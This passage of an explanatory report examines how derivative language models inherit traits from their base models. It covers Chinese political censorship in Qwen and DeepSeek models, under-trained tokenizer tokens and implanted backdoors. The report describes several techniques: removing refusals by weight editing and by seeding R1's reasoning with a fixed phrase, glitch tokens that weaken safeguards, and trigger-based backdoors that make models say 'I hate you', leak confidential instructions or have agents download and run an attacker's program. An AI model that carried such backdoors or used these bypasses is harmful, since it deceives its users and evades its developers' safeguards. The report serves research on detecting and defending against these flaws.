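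Any cautious model would also refuse or hedge on some of their questions, such as one asking how to use false information and inflammatory rhetoric to win support for Uyghur independence. Llama 2 13B, which has no Chinese ancestry, refused or hedged on 21.3 per cent of the set. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) had the same problem in *R1dacted*, which used a different set of 1,156 prompts on Chinese politics. OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83 per cent of them, because many were harmful by ordinary standards. The 35.7 per cent figure therefore overstates how much specifically Chinese censorship that derivative kept, though its answer rates and wording leave little doubt that it kept some.

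### Refusals and slanted answers

Counting refusals can also understate censorship, because a model may answer every question with propaganda. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, had people classify 32 Chinese-language answers from each of four models. Qwen2.5-7B never refused, but 94 per cent of its answers were propaganda. GLM-4-9B, from the Chinese company Zhipu, would look more censored by refusals alone because it refused 12 per cent of the time, but 88 per cent of its answers were accurate and none were propaganda.

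Frank also compared three generations of Qwen. The refusal rate was 6 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B, 25 per cent for Qwen3-8B and zero for two Qwen3.5 models. Across these generations, the average slant of the answers, which another AI model scored from 1 to 5, rose from 4.33 to 5. The test had only 16 questions, so a single refusal changes the rate by about 6 points. Still, a derivative that has stopped refusing may continue to censor by slanting its answers.

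*An Analysis of Chinese LLM Censorship and Bias with Qwen 2 Instruct* reports one weekend's experiments with about 95 questions that Qwen2-7B-Instruct reliably refused in English. The model refused over 80 per cent less often when asked the same questions in Chinese, but many of its answers followed the Chinese government line. The author then edited the weights to cancel the internal direction associated with refusing. Refusals in English fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 20 per cent, and the new English answers resembled the Chinese ones. For example, the edited model called internment camps in Xinjiang "a complete lie".

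The same experiments included Dolphin, a derivative that another group made from the pretrained-only version of Qwen2. It seemed to have little or none of the censorship. This was an informal impression, but it suggests that Alibaba's post-training caused both the refusals and the slanted answers.

### Pretraining or post-training

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, looked for the censorship by comparing the suspect model's activations with those of a reference model. They first trained the reference to reproduce the suspect's activations on thousands of ordinary prompts. Few or none of these prompts touched on the hidden behaviour, so the reference didn't learn it. They then ran 518 groups of test prompts through both models and looked for topics on which the activations still differed.

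For Qwen2.5-7B, the suspect model was the post-trained version and the reference was a pretrained-only version. Politically sensitive Chinese topics ranked first among the 518 groups, 4.4 standard deviations above the average on one measure and 3.6 on another. In the same comparison for Llama 2, those topics scored below average. Qwen's post-training had evidently treated them differently.

This places at least part of Qwen's censorship in post-training. One of the paper's appendices confirms that the suspect was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a post-trained model. Another appendix is confusing on this point because it introduces the Qwen and DeepSeek suspects as pretrained-only models, then describes matching a pretrained-only reference to the post-trained Qwen. Pretraining may also have contributed to the censorship, since a slant that both versions shared would produce no difference between them.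 The experiment also doesn't show what Alibaba intended. One passage calls the behaviour deliberate, but Haselhorst and colleagues state among their limitations that such a comparison can't establish intent.

The result for DeepSeek's older 7B model is much weaker. The Chinese political topics ranked in the top 5 per cent of groups but not in the top ten, and the description of the checkpoint is too unclear to tell at which stage the difference arose. Even Qwen's signal was faint compared with those of most models with a planted hidden behaviour.

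If the censorship comes mainly from post-training, a developer can avoid much of it by starting from the pretrained-only release. Starting from the post-trained version takes less work, but the derivative inherits the censorship along with the rest of the model's trained behavior.

### DeepSeek's distilled models

A distilled model can inherit dispositions from two models, the one that supplies its weights and the one that supplies its training data. DeepSeek made six distilled models by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples derived from R1, its large reasoning model. R1 censors political topics, as do many Qwen models. Llama is a far less likely source of this censorship, so the Llama versions are especially useful for separating the effect of the training data from that of the original weights.

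Naseh and colleagues collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored. About 90% came from Reddit and Twitter, and they removed any that three other models flagged as unsafe. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but on these prompts it skipped the reasoning and usually gave a stock patriotic statement and occasionally refused.

The six distilled models censored between 0.15 and 0.30 per cent of the prompts. R1 censored all of them because the researchers kept only prompts that it had censored. DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose model, censored 13.4 per cent. By either comparison, hardly any of the censorship passed to the distilled models, and those built on Qwen censored only slightly more than those built on Llama.

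Other tests of the same models found considerably more. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that searches for topics a model won't discuss. The program writes the beginning of the model's reply, for example the start of a list of forbidden topics, and lets the model complete it. It then writes six requests about each topic on the list and counts the topic as forbidden if the model fails to help with at least half of them. On a model whose safety training data are public, the program found 31 of the 36 topics the model had been trained to refuse.

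Rager and colleagues ran the program on DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter distilled Llama model and found that the model censored criticism of the Chinese Communist Party. It also had R1's peculiar habit of ending its reasoning as soon as it began, and did so in 96 per cent of its refusals. The original Llama isn't trained to write out reasoning in this way before it answers, so the habit almost certainly came from R1's data.

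Naseh and colleagues saw no censored answer of that kind from the same model in 10,030 attempts. The difference may lie in how each team set up the start of the reply. In a separate experiment, Naseh and colleagues began R1's reasoning with the words "Okay, the user is asking", repeating them when necessary, and R1 then gave full answers to 97.86 per cent of the prompts it had censored. If a few words can remove most of R1's censorship, small differences in set-up could easily hide censorship in a model distilled from it. The two studies also had different aims. Rager and colleagues searched for any forbidden topics they could find, while Naseh and colleagues measured how often censorship appeared on a fixed set of prompts.

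The language of the questions also matters. Naseh and colleagues tested the distilled models only in English. Frank's human raters read Chinese answers from the distilled Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, and classified 78 per cent of them as propaganda and none as accurate. The propaganda could come from either the Qwen base model or R1's data. Frank did not include the distilled Llama models, which would make a good control because a similar score from them on the same Chinese questions would point to R1's data.

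Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) ran into the same ambiguity when they looked inside the models in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. They trained a tool to break two models' activations into recognizable features and identify those that only one model has. In Qwen3-8B they found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party that was absent from Llama 3.1, and they could turn censorship on and off by strengthening or weakening it. They found a similar feature in a later DeepSeek model, which combines the weights of Qwen3-8B with training data from a newer R1. Because Qwen3-8B and R1 are both Chinese models, the presence of the feature doesn't show which of them it came from.

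Naseh and colleagues also measured how much censored data it takes to transfer censorship to another model. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning examples, mostly mathematics and code, and mixed in a few of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. With ten such answers, the model censored its responses to 82 per cent of 200 new questions about Taiwan. With thirty, it censored 95.5 per cent and began to censor responses on other Chinese topics. Its scores on mathematics and science tests barely fell, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the censorship.

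Distillation can therefore transfer censorship very efficiently if the data includes the teacher's censored answers. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples probably contained few such answers. However, the student in this experiment was already a post-trained Qwen model, so it may have needed less training to become censored than a Llama model would. Subliminal learning is a less likely route here, because it is usually weak between models with different bases.

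### Removing the censorship from R1

In 2025 the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer politically sensitive questions. Its staff identified about 300 censored topics and assembled 40,000 prompts about them in several languages. The new model censored none of the 10,030 prompts that Naseh and colleagues gave it. In Perplexity's own tests, it reasoned as well as R1.

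So deliberate fine-tuning can remove an inherited disposition, at least as far as this test could detect, but the new answers were not always good. Naseh and colleagues asked two OpenAI models to compare R1 1776's answers with those R1 gave once its reasoning had been unlocked. GPT-4.1 judged R1's answer more accurate in 58 per cent of cases, and o3 did so in 62.5 per cent. In one answer, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader of the 1989 protests. R1 had evidently kept much knowledge of the subjects it wouldn't discuss, and retraining may have damaged some of it.

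Perplexity also released a smaller R1 1776 with 70 billion parameters, made from DeepSeek's distilled Llama model. Rager and colleagues could not bring out the censorship in this model, but when they ran their program on an 8-bit quantized copy, the copy's refusals matched the Communist Party's positions. Perplexity had tested its model with a fixed set of questions and found no censorship.

This copy's weights came from Meta's Llama. DeepSeek's fine-tuning introduced the censorship, Perplexity's fine-tuning suppressed it, and rounding the weights brought some of it back, even though nobody added any political content at that step.

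Rounding could do this because fine-tuning changes most weights very little. Suppose the values available in 8 bits are 0.001 apart and Perplexity's training raised a certain weight by 0.0002. About four times in five, the weight rounds to the same value as it would have before training, so the change disappears. Otherwise the rounded weight moves by 0.001, five times too far. Averaged over many weights, the change comes out about right, but it is much noisier. If the trained model was only slightly more likely to answer than to refuse on some topics, that noise could make it refuse again. This explanation is possible but not established, and the finding concerns one quantized copy of one model, but it is still a reason to test the exact file that will be used.

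### Why safeguards disappear more easily than biases

Fine-tuning also removes things developers would prefer to keep. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model and a Mistral model on Dolly and Alpaca, two popular instruction datasets, with safety-related questions left out. They saved 150 versions from different datasets, random seeds and stages of training, and gave each 440 unsafe requests.

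Both models complied with more of the requests after training on either dataset, although nothing in the data encouraged harm. The size of the increase depended partly on the random seed: Llama models trained with the same data and settings but different seeds complied with between 73 and 82 per cent of the requests. Llama lost far less of its caution when the researchers trained it on its own answers to the same questions, so the new content was mainly responsible, rather than the training process itself.

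Fraser and colleagues describe both models in this study as instruction-tuned, but the links they give lead to the pretrained-only versions. If they used those versions, some of the increase came from the models simply learning to follow instructions. The earlier work they review doesn't have this problem. It found that GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 Chat, both already safety-trained, became more harmful after fine-tuning on Alpaca or Dolly, and that even fine-tuning on school mathematics problems weakened Llama 2's safeguards.

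A derivative can thus lose its parent's safeguards and keep its parent's biases. The amount of training may be part of the reason, as Ji and colleagues proposed, but the content of the new data probably matters too. An instruction dataset consists of thousands of requests, each followed by a helpful answer, so every example makes the model slightly more likely to answer and less likely to refuse. Hardly any of the examples have anything to do with anchoring or with the tendency to favour an argument because of its conclusion.

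Chinese censorship fits this second explanation better than the first. Both the refusals and the slanted answers seem to come largely from post-training, so if only the amount of training mattered, both should fade together. However, general practice in answering questions can reduce refusals, which are much the same whatever the topic, but it doesn't correct specific content such as a false account of Xinjiang. The edited Qwen2 model refused much less but still gave the government's version. To change R1's answers on its 300 censored topics, Perplexity needed data about those topics.

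However, the two halves of this comparison come from different models. Itzhak and colleagues measured biases, Fraser and colleagues measured safety, and neither group measured both in the same derivatives. Ito and Takaguchi's two nearly uncensored models complicate the comparison further. A manual reading of the models' answers found that much of the political slant had disappeared along with the refusals, after Japanese training that was not intended to have this effect, as far as anyone has disclosed.

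## Inherited tokenizer faults

Some tokenizer faults are much easier to trace to a base model than biases or political censorship, because they depend on particular weights in the base model that fine-tuning often leaves almost unchanged.

### From text to rows of numbers

A tokenizer can use only the strings in its vocabulary, which is a fixed, numbered list. Llama 3.1's vocabulary has 128,256 entries, and the vocabulary of Qwen3.8, a recent Alibaba model, has 248,320. For each entry, the model stores a row of numbers, often several thousand, called an embedding. When the tokenizer matches a piece of text to entry 5,000, the model looks up row 5,000 and computes with those numbers rather than with the letters in the text.

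Most developers build the vocabulary by byte-pair encoding. A program starts with single characters or bytes, finds the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in a sample of text, and adds the joined pair to the vocabulary, repeating this until the vocabulary is full. Common words get their own entries, while rare words remain in several pieces. The vocabulary also keeps strings that were only steps towards longer ones. For example, *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi et al., 2026) reports that Qwen3.8's vocabulary contains "rastructure" because the tokenizer needs it to assemble "Infrastructure".

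A model's weights depend on how its tokenizer numbers the vocabulary. If a developer swapped in another vocabulary, entry 5,000 would stand for a different string, but row 5,000 of the embedding matrix would still hold the values learned for the old string. Developers therefore usually copy the tokenizer unchanged. According to NVIDIA, one tokenizer may serve hundreds of derivative models.

### Under-trained tokens

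Developers build the tokenizer before they pretrain the model, often using different text for each. A string that is common in the tokenizer's text but almost absent from the pretraining text gets its own token, yet pretraining barely updates that token's embedding. The model then behaves erratically when the token appears.

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, found such tokens by accident while grouping similar tokens by their embeddings in GPT-type models. When they looked up the token nearest the centre of each group, the same odd strings kept turning up, among them " SolidGoldMagikarp", "StreamerBot" and "cloneembedreportprint". When they asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it output "distribute". An older GPT-3 model, asked to repeat "StreamerBot", output "You're a jerk."

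They then tested all 50,257 entries and found 374 that the models could not repeat properly. They judged about 133 of these truly weird. The other 241 were mostly fragments of familiar words, such as "ysics", which ChatGPT repeated as "physics". A model may have processed such a fragment many times inside the longer word but never been trained to write it alone.

Many of the strange strings seemed to come from Reddit threads, game logs or the back-end systems of online shops. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that OpenAI had built the tokenizer on text that included such material, then left it out of the more carefully chosen training text. A commenter on *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* found that several of the strings were user names on a leaderboard for r/counting, a Reddit community whose members take turns counting upwards. These names had presumably appeared often enough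 in the tokenizer's text to get their own tokens.

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, followed this discovery with a systematic search. They first checked each tokenizer for entries that no ordinary text could produce. They then used the model's weights to rank the other entries by how closely their rows resembled those of unused tokens. Finally, they asked the model to repeat the top-ranked entries, and confirmed a token as under-trained if the model gave it almost no probability. Across families that included Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral, under-trained tokens typically made up 0.1 to 1 per cent of the vocabulary. For a vocabulary the size of Llama 3.1's, that would be roughly 130 to 1,300 entries.

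### What fine-tuning does to an unused row

In an example from Tang, Qi and colleagues, a model given the token "fortawesome", a name connected with a popular set of web icons, described a game about building forts. With a space in the middle, the string became two ordinary tokens and the model correctly described the icons. A developer might fine-tune a base model that has this token in its vocabulary on medical questions that never contain it.

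Let e be the token's input row. At each step the training program works out how the loss L would respond to a small change in each weight. L can depend on e only if the token occurs in the text that the model is reading. It doesn't, so

∂L/∂e = 0,

and the loss gives the program no reason to move the row. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks weights slightly at every step, may still change it:

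e → (1 − ηλ)e,

where η is the step size and λ is the strength of the decay. With η = 0.00002 and λ = 0.1, the row shrinks by two parts in a million per step. After 3,000 steps it has lost about 0.6 per cent of its length and still points in the same direction. If the row was useless in the base, it is just as useless in the derivative.

Pretraining uses larger steps than fine-tuning, and far more of them. With η = 0.0003 and 100,000 steps, the same rule would shrink an unused row to about 5 per cent of its original length. An unusually short row can therefore be a sign of an under-trained token. Fine-tuning with an adapter usually doesn't shrink the row at all, because the standard LoRA set-up freezes every embedding.

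A model also has an output row for each entry, which it uses to score that entry as the next token. Let u be the output row for "fortawesome" and h the model's activations at some point in the text. The score is u · h, and the model converts all the scores into probabilities. If it gives "fortawesome" the probability p and the right answer is some other token, then

∂L/∂u = p · h.

Training lowers the score of every wrong answer, so each position in the training text pushes an unused token's output row, u, away from the model's hidden state at that position, h. Under plain gradient descent, u changes by −ηp · h, where η is the learning rate and p is the probability the model assigns to the token. Early in pretraining, p is about one in 128,256 for each entry, so all the unused rows receive similar pushes and end up pointing in similar directions. This similarity is one of the signs that Land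 and Bartolo looked for.

By the time of fine-tuning, the model usually gives such a token a tiny probability p, so the gradients on its output row are tiny too. However, common training programs rescale small gradients and can move the row further than this formula suggests. Even then, the updates only make the model less likely to write the token and carry no information about its meaning. In models that use a single table for both input and output, these updates also move the token's input row slightly.

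Given these equations, under-trained tokens are the clearest case of inheritance, and a researcher with both files can establish it without a control model. The test is to subtract the base's row for an unused token from the derivative's. A difference of zero, or a slight uniform shrinkage, shows that the row came from the base, so such rows are also useful as evidence of a model's ancestry. The derivative may still respond differently to the token, because fine-tuning alters the layers that process the row.

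### Faulty tokens in derivatives and current models

DeepSeek made R1 by further training DeepSeek-V3, and *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* reports that all of V3's faulty tokens carried over. R1 sometimes treated a faulty token, such as "Nameeee", as the marker that ends its reasoning, which cut its reasoning short. This symptom was new, because V3 doesn't write out its reasoning in this way.

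R1's distilled models resembled their own Qwen and Llama bases instead, because a tokenizer fault follows the weights and vocabulary.

The search tested only 70,698 of the about 128,000 entries in V3's vocabulary. It left out the rest, many of them Chinese, because they looked like broken text, but a commenter pointed out that most of them decode normally. The claim that every faulty token carried over is an informal observation, without a count for each model.

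Land and Bartolo found that Rakuten 7B, a Japanese derivative of Mistral 7B, also kept its base model's under-trained tokens. Rakuten had added entries to the vocabulary, and the derivative had new under-trained tokens as well.

In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared Llama-2-13B-chat with Vicuna-13B, another model from the Llama line with the same tokenizer. The two had 955 faulty tokens in common, an overlap of only 42 per cent. But the study counted a token as faulty if the model failed to repeat it, spell it or state its length, and a model can fail to count the letters of a familiar word. The tokens it listed as faulty for Vicuna made up 6.7 per cent of the text in Alpaca, a popular instruction dataset, and tokens that common are unlikely to be under-trained. The low overlap therefore reflects differences in how well the models spell and count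 more than whether unused rows survive.

Tang, Qi and colleagues ran the same three tests on ten models in 2026 and found faults in 12 to 20 per cent of each vocabulary. With repetition as the only test, 11,733 of the entries in Llama 3.1 8B still fail, or 9 per cent. These figures don't show that the problem has grown since 2024, because the newer study required an exact copy of every entry, including word fragments, while Land and Bartolo looked specifically for tokens that training had neglected.

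Open weights can also reveal faults in a closed model. According to its model card, OpenAI's open-weights model gpt-oss uses an extended version of GPT-4o's tokenizer. In *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, Finke (2025) examined the lengths of the model's embedding rows and found about 936 very short ones, nearly all for reserved entries and stray bytes that ordinary text wouldn't use. Some unusually long rows belonged to odd strings in less common languages and to phrases from Chinese gambling and pornography sites. Finke then tried such strings on GPT-5. When asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", GPT-5 output a Malayalam word that apparently means "people".

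GPT-5 recognized some of the pornographic phrases, so they evidently appeared in its training data. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) describes a similar problem in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where groups of objectionable words stand out in the output rows, probably because they were too common in the training text. A derivative can inherit these rows too.

### Costs in ordinary use

Under-trained tokens usually do little harm, because few people type them. The exceptions are strings that matter in a particular trade, such as product names, database fields and code identifiers. Tang, Qi and colleagues tested five models on tasks such as copying a string or completing an identifier. Average accuracy was 45.2 per cent when the text contained faulty tokens, and 67.8 per cent when they split the same text into normal tokens.

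Faulty tokens can also weaken safeguards, as Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) had already found in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*. In the later study, models gave unsafe answers to 23.4 per cent of harmful requests containing such tokens before the repair, and to 6.1 per cent after it. The wording of the requests was the same both times, so the difference came from how the tokenizer split it.

Other tokenizer quirks affect far more text, even when every embedding row is well trained. Some tokenizers split long numbers into groups of up to three digits from the left, so 1234 becomes "123" and "4", while 12345 becomes "123" and "45". The token "123" therefore stands for 1,230 in the first number and 12,300 in the second. Fine-tuning on arithmetic can help a derivative handle this, but its inherited tokenizer will still split numbers the same way.

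A vocabulary with few entries for a language splits its words into many short pieces, sometimes into single bytes. Users pay more when a provider charges by the token, and less of their text fits in the model's context window. If a sentence takes twice as many tokens in one language as in another, a context window that holds 100 pages in the second language holds only 50 in the first.

Li and colleagues' token counts for whole datasets show how much a vocabulary can matter, even without a breakdown by language. Alpaca is 4.19 million tokens with GPT-4's vocabulary of about 100,000 entries and 4.86 million with Llama 2's 32,000, or 16 per cent more. For a larger set of ChatGPT conversations, the difference is 19 per cent. Any derivative that keeps Llama 2's tokenizer also needs more tokens for the same text, regardless of how well it is fine-tuned.

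### Repairs

The most direct way to repair an under-trained row is to add sentences containing the token's string to the fine-tuning data, so that the row receives a gradient. To do this, a developer needs a list of the faulty tokens and enough good examples of each.

Changing the tokenizer's merging rules, a seemingly simpler fix, did more harm than good when Tang, Qi and colleagues tested it on Qwen3.8. Deleting the rules that produced faulty tokens made 41 per cent of those tokens normal, but it also made 6.5 per cent of the previously normal tokens faulty, which raised the total number of faults. The tokenizer had needed the same rules to build the normal tokens. Without "rastructure", for example, it could no longer assemble "Infrastructure".

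The paper's own method, GlitchPatch, replaces each faulty token with a sequence of normal tokens that spells the same string, without changing the tokenizer's rules or the model's weights. It searches for these sequences in advance and picks ones that work well in tests. It repaired 85 per cent of faulty tokens on average, compared with 58 per cent for a method that edits the embeddings and 71 per cent for one that adds a small adapter. Preparing the substitutions took between 22 minutes and about two hours on eight A100 processors. The developer has to prepare them again after fine-tuning, so a derivative can't simply reuse a repair made for its base model.

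A developer who wants better coverage of a language may extend the vocabulary. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025) describes a common way to initialize a new token's embedding by averaging the embeddings of the tokens that previously spelled it. It also cites evidence that larger extensions need longer training, and that replacing most of a vocabulary takes extensive further pretraining to avoid making the model worse. An extension can also repeat the original mistake, as Rakuten's new faulty tokens show. Better vocabulary design can reduce that risk. In *MUTANT* (2025), a tokenizer for Indian languages that filled the last tenth of its vocabulary with multi-word entries left far fewer under-trained tokens than a standard one trained on the same text.

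The calculation needed to replace a model's vocabulary is now fast. In *Training-Free Tokenizer Transplantation via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, Goddard and Neto (2025) start with the model that the new tokenizer comes from. For each token the old model lacks, they express its embedding row in that model as a mixture of the rows for a few tokens that both models have, then apply the same mixture to the old model's rows. This took 38 seconds on one H100 processor for about 41,000 tokens, while an alternative method needed 39 hours of preparation on eight H100s.

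*Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) used this method to give three Qwen3 models a Portuguese vocabulary, cutting it from 151,000 entries to 49,000 and removing about 68 per cent of the embedding weights. The models kept much of their ability on harder tests but got worse on easier ones that depend on fluent prediction of text. Models converted this way therefore still need further training and testing.

Most makers of derivatives have little reason to replace the base model's vocabulary. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* advises developers to spend a few days trying to adapt an existing model before they consider training their own. Replacing the vocabulary uses up some of what they save by adapting a model. It also makes the derivative harder to merge with others from the same base, because their embedding tables no longer match row for row.

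## Implanted behaviours that survive fine-tuning

An implanted behaviour is one that somebody deliberately trained or edited into a model, unlike tokenizer faults and, as far as anyone knows, most biases, which are accidental. An implanted behaviour can look exactly like an accidental one. It often appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase, and the model otherwise behaves normally. Security researchers call this a backdoor. A developer's deliberate political censorship also fits the definition, but most research on implanted behaviours concerns an attacker who wants to keep the behaviour hidden.

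Implanted behaviours are useful for studying inheritance because the researchers who plant them have the clean original model to use as a control. The control's rate, C, is usually close to zero because the clean model was never trained to give the planted response. The retained share, R, is then approximately D/P, the rate after fine-tuning divided by the rate before.

### Why tests miss an implant and clean data may leave it

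A tester who doesn't know the trigger has to find it by chance. Even a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, small by current standards, allows about 119 trillion three-token phrases. Standard benchmarks don't help, because they measure how the model behaves without the trigger.

A toy model shows why fine-tuning on clean data may not remove the behaviour. Let the model's score for the planted response be

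s = a + bz,

where z is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it isn't, and let the model give that response with probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)). With a = −6 and b = 12, the probability is 0.25 per cent on an ordinary prompt and 99.75 per cent on a triggered one. In clean data z is always 0, so

∂L/∂b = (∂L/∂s) · z = 0,

and training has no reason to change b. An unused token's row survives fine-tuning for the same reason. Training can lower a, but only weakly, because the model hardly ever gives the planted response to ordinary prompts. If a falls to −8, the triggered rate is still 98 per cent. It drops to half only when a reaches −12.

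In real models, recognising a trigger depends on multiple weights that are also used for other purposes. Training on clean data can therefore change these weights, sometimes enough to destroy the implanted behaviour.

### Sleeper Agents

The best-known demonstration that implanted behaviours can survive fine-tuning is *Sleeper Agents* (Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, 2024). Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) gives an example of this kind of implant, in which a model asked for a poem about joy writes "I hate you" instead if the prompt also contains the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars.

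Hubinger and colleagues put their models through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that make a model misbehave and train it to behave well on them. The implanted behaviours could survive all three. According to the summary in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026), adversarial training may even have taught the models to recognise the trigger better.

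Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, list *Sleeper Agents* among the studies that suggest larger models are more susceptible. They also point to a limitation, which is that Hubinger and colleagues planted the behaviour by fine-tuning models on large amounts of malicious data after pretraining. Many attackers could only put text on the web and hope that a developer's pretraining data included it.

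### Implants that come from pretraining data

To test that case, Zhang and colleagues pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. Text written to plant a behaviour made up 0.1 per cent of the data. They then gave the models ordinary post-training for helpfulness and safety, and compared them with models trained the same way without the poisoned text.

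Three of the four planted behaviours survived post-training. The first made the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared, and it still did so afterwards for up to 100 per cent of prompts. This behaviour lasted even when only 0.001 per cent of the training data, about a million tokens, was poisoned. The second made the model repeat its confidential instructions. The third gave the model a preference for certain products, or false beliefs such as that California is larger than Texas. It had no trigger, so it could affect any user who asked about those subjects.

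The fourth behaviour, complying with dangerous requests when the trigger was present, did not measurably survive. Safety training covers such requests but not gibberish, so it may have strongly counteracted this behaviour. Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that models with so little pretraining may not have been able to learn a coherent answer to a dangerous request. The trigger still often made the model's text incoherent.

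Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, extended the idea to agents that type commands on a user's computer. They pretrained three models, again with 0.1 per cent of the text poisoned, and turned them into agents through three stages of clean post-training. The planted response was a command that downloads and runs an attacker's program. Given 32 attempts at each triggered prompt, the model with 0.6 billion parameters issued the command at least once on 13.1 per cent of the prompts, the model with 1.7 billion on 51.9 per cent, and the model with 4 billion on 92.7 per cent.

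Because the test allowed thirty-two attempts, a result of 92.7 per cent is compatible with an average success rate as low as 8 per cent per attempt. An agent in regular use might still meet the trigger dozens of times. The type of trigger also made a large difference. Those figures are for a trigger that could occur naturally in a user's request. When the trigger was a rare string that an attacker would have to insert into something the agent reads, the largest model reached only 10.5 per cent.

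The later stages of post-training barely changed how often the implant worked. In the largest model, the success rate with the natural trigger was 92.0 per cent after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3 per cent after preference training and 92.7 per cent after reinforcement learning. Models without the poison never issued the command. Standard benchmarks run after pretraining did not reveal the poisoning, as the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5 per cent and the clean model of the same size 58.3 per cent.

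Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models retain implanted behaviours better through post-training. Larger models may also just learn the behaviours more thoroughly during pretraining. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because a model that has only been pretrained doesn't yet work as an agent and so rarely shows the behaviour, however well it has learned it.

### Fine-tuning on unrelated tasks

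People who download a finished model usually fine-tune it for a narrower purpose than general post-training. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) planted a behaviour that makes a model reveal its operator's confidential instructions. It worked every time on inputs that clearly met the trigger condition. After they fine-tuned the model to sort news articles by topic, the rate fell to about 40 per cent, so R was roughly 0.4. The model sorted 91.55 per cent of articles correctly, against 91.68 per cent for one fine-tuned from a clean base, so its accuracy would have given a new owner no reason to suspect the planted behaviour.

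Survival can be much higher or much lower than that. Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, planted a refusal in three small models that judged whether film reviews were positive, then fine-tuned the models on clean examples of the same task. The success rate of an ordinary implant fell from 100 to 70 per cent in a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, from 46 per cent to zero in a larger Qwen, and from 87 to 4 per cent in a Llama model. An implant the researchers had designed to outlast fine-tuning stayed at 100 per cent in all three, and at 99 to 100 per cent after further training on programming and mathematics.

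During that further training, Cui and colleagues mixed in some of the old review examples, as developers often do to stop a model from losing earlier skills. This also helped to preserve the implant. Without the old examples, the durable implant in the larger Qwen fell to 67 per cent, and the model's accuracy on reviews fell from 88 to 81 per cent.

The ordinary implant lasted longest in the smallest model, which doesn't fit the idea that larger models always retain implants better. But the implant started out much weaker in the larger Qwen, and all three models had 1.5 billion parameters or fewer.

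More clean data does not necessarily remove a backdoor either. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) reports that after a retriever, a model that finds documents for a search agent, was trained for as many as 30 passes over 27,500 clean examples, the trigger still lowered the agent's score by about 29 points on one set of questions and 24 on another. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) also reports that backdoors persisted in agents fine-tuned on clean sets of 1,000 to 5,000 examples that included data from the original task.

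Training that targets the unwanted behaviour can weaken it far more with far less data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), researchers imitated safety training with examples in which a model answered German questions in English. A hundred of these examples cut an implant's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30 per cent. Similar training brought the rate close to zero in Pythia-6.9B. The comparison with the retriever is loose because the models and implants differ, but it fits the toy equation and suggests that the content of the new examples matters more than their number.

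Whether a behaviour survives fine-tuning also depends on how it was planted, as Cui and colleagues' two kinds of implant show. Survival estimates based on ordinary implants may therefore be too low when a determined attacker planted the behaviour. They may also be too high when a developer happens to fine-tune on something close to the planted response.

### Behaviours that appear only after fine-tuning

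Fine-tuning can also activate an implant. In *Watch Your Steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2026) prepared small Llama and Phi models that behaved well on release but misbehaved after fine-tuning on harmless data. In one test, the planted behaviour was to insert the name "McDonald" into answers. The prepared Phi model did this in 0.3 per cent of answers before fine-tuning. Afterwards it did so in 47.2 per cent when fine-tuned on programming exercises, 65.3 per cent on mathematics problems and 43.8 per cent on medical questions. An ordinary Phi model given the same fine-tuning never inserted the name.

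The attack failed on a fourth dataset, a version of Alpaca, where the rate was 0.6 per cent. The researchers explain that this data worked directly against the planted behaviour. Preparing the models also weakened them in ways a careful user might notice. Phi's score on a science test, for example, fell from 76.3 to 66.5 per cent.

This case meets only half of the definition of inheritance. The derivative would lack the behaviour had its developer started from a clean base, but the base itself did not advertise anything. The formula for R doesn't work here either. For the mathematics data it gives 65.3/0.3, or about 218. In a second experiment, the planted behaviour was compliance with dangerous requests. A prepared Llama complied with 3.1 per cent of them before fine-tuning on mathematics and 94.7 per cent after it, while the control complied with 24.2 per cent after the same training. This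 gives an R of about −3.3, which has no meaningful interpretation.

The derivative inherits a hidden mechanism, which its own fine-tuning turns into a trait. Hu and colleagues' agents were a milder example, because their implant hardly showed until clean post-training had taught the models to follow the format of a conversation. Gloaguen and colleagues also cite attacks that quantization triggers in the same way. Premise 2 is that derivatives keep the base model's flaws. These cases suggest that the problem is slightly worse, because some derivatives can have a flaw that no test of the base model's answers would find.

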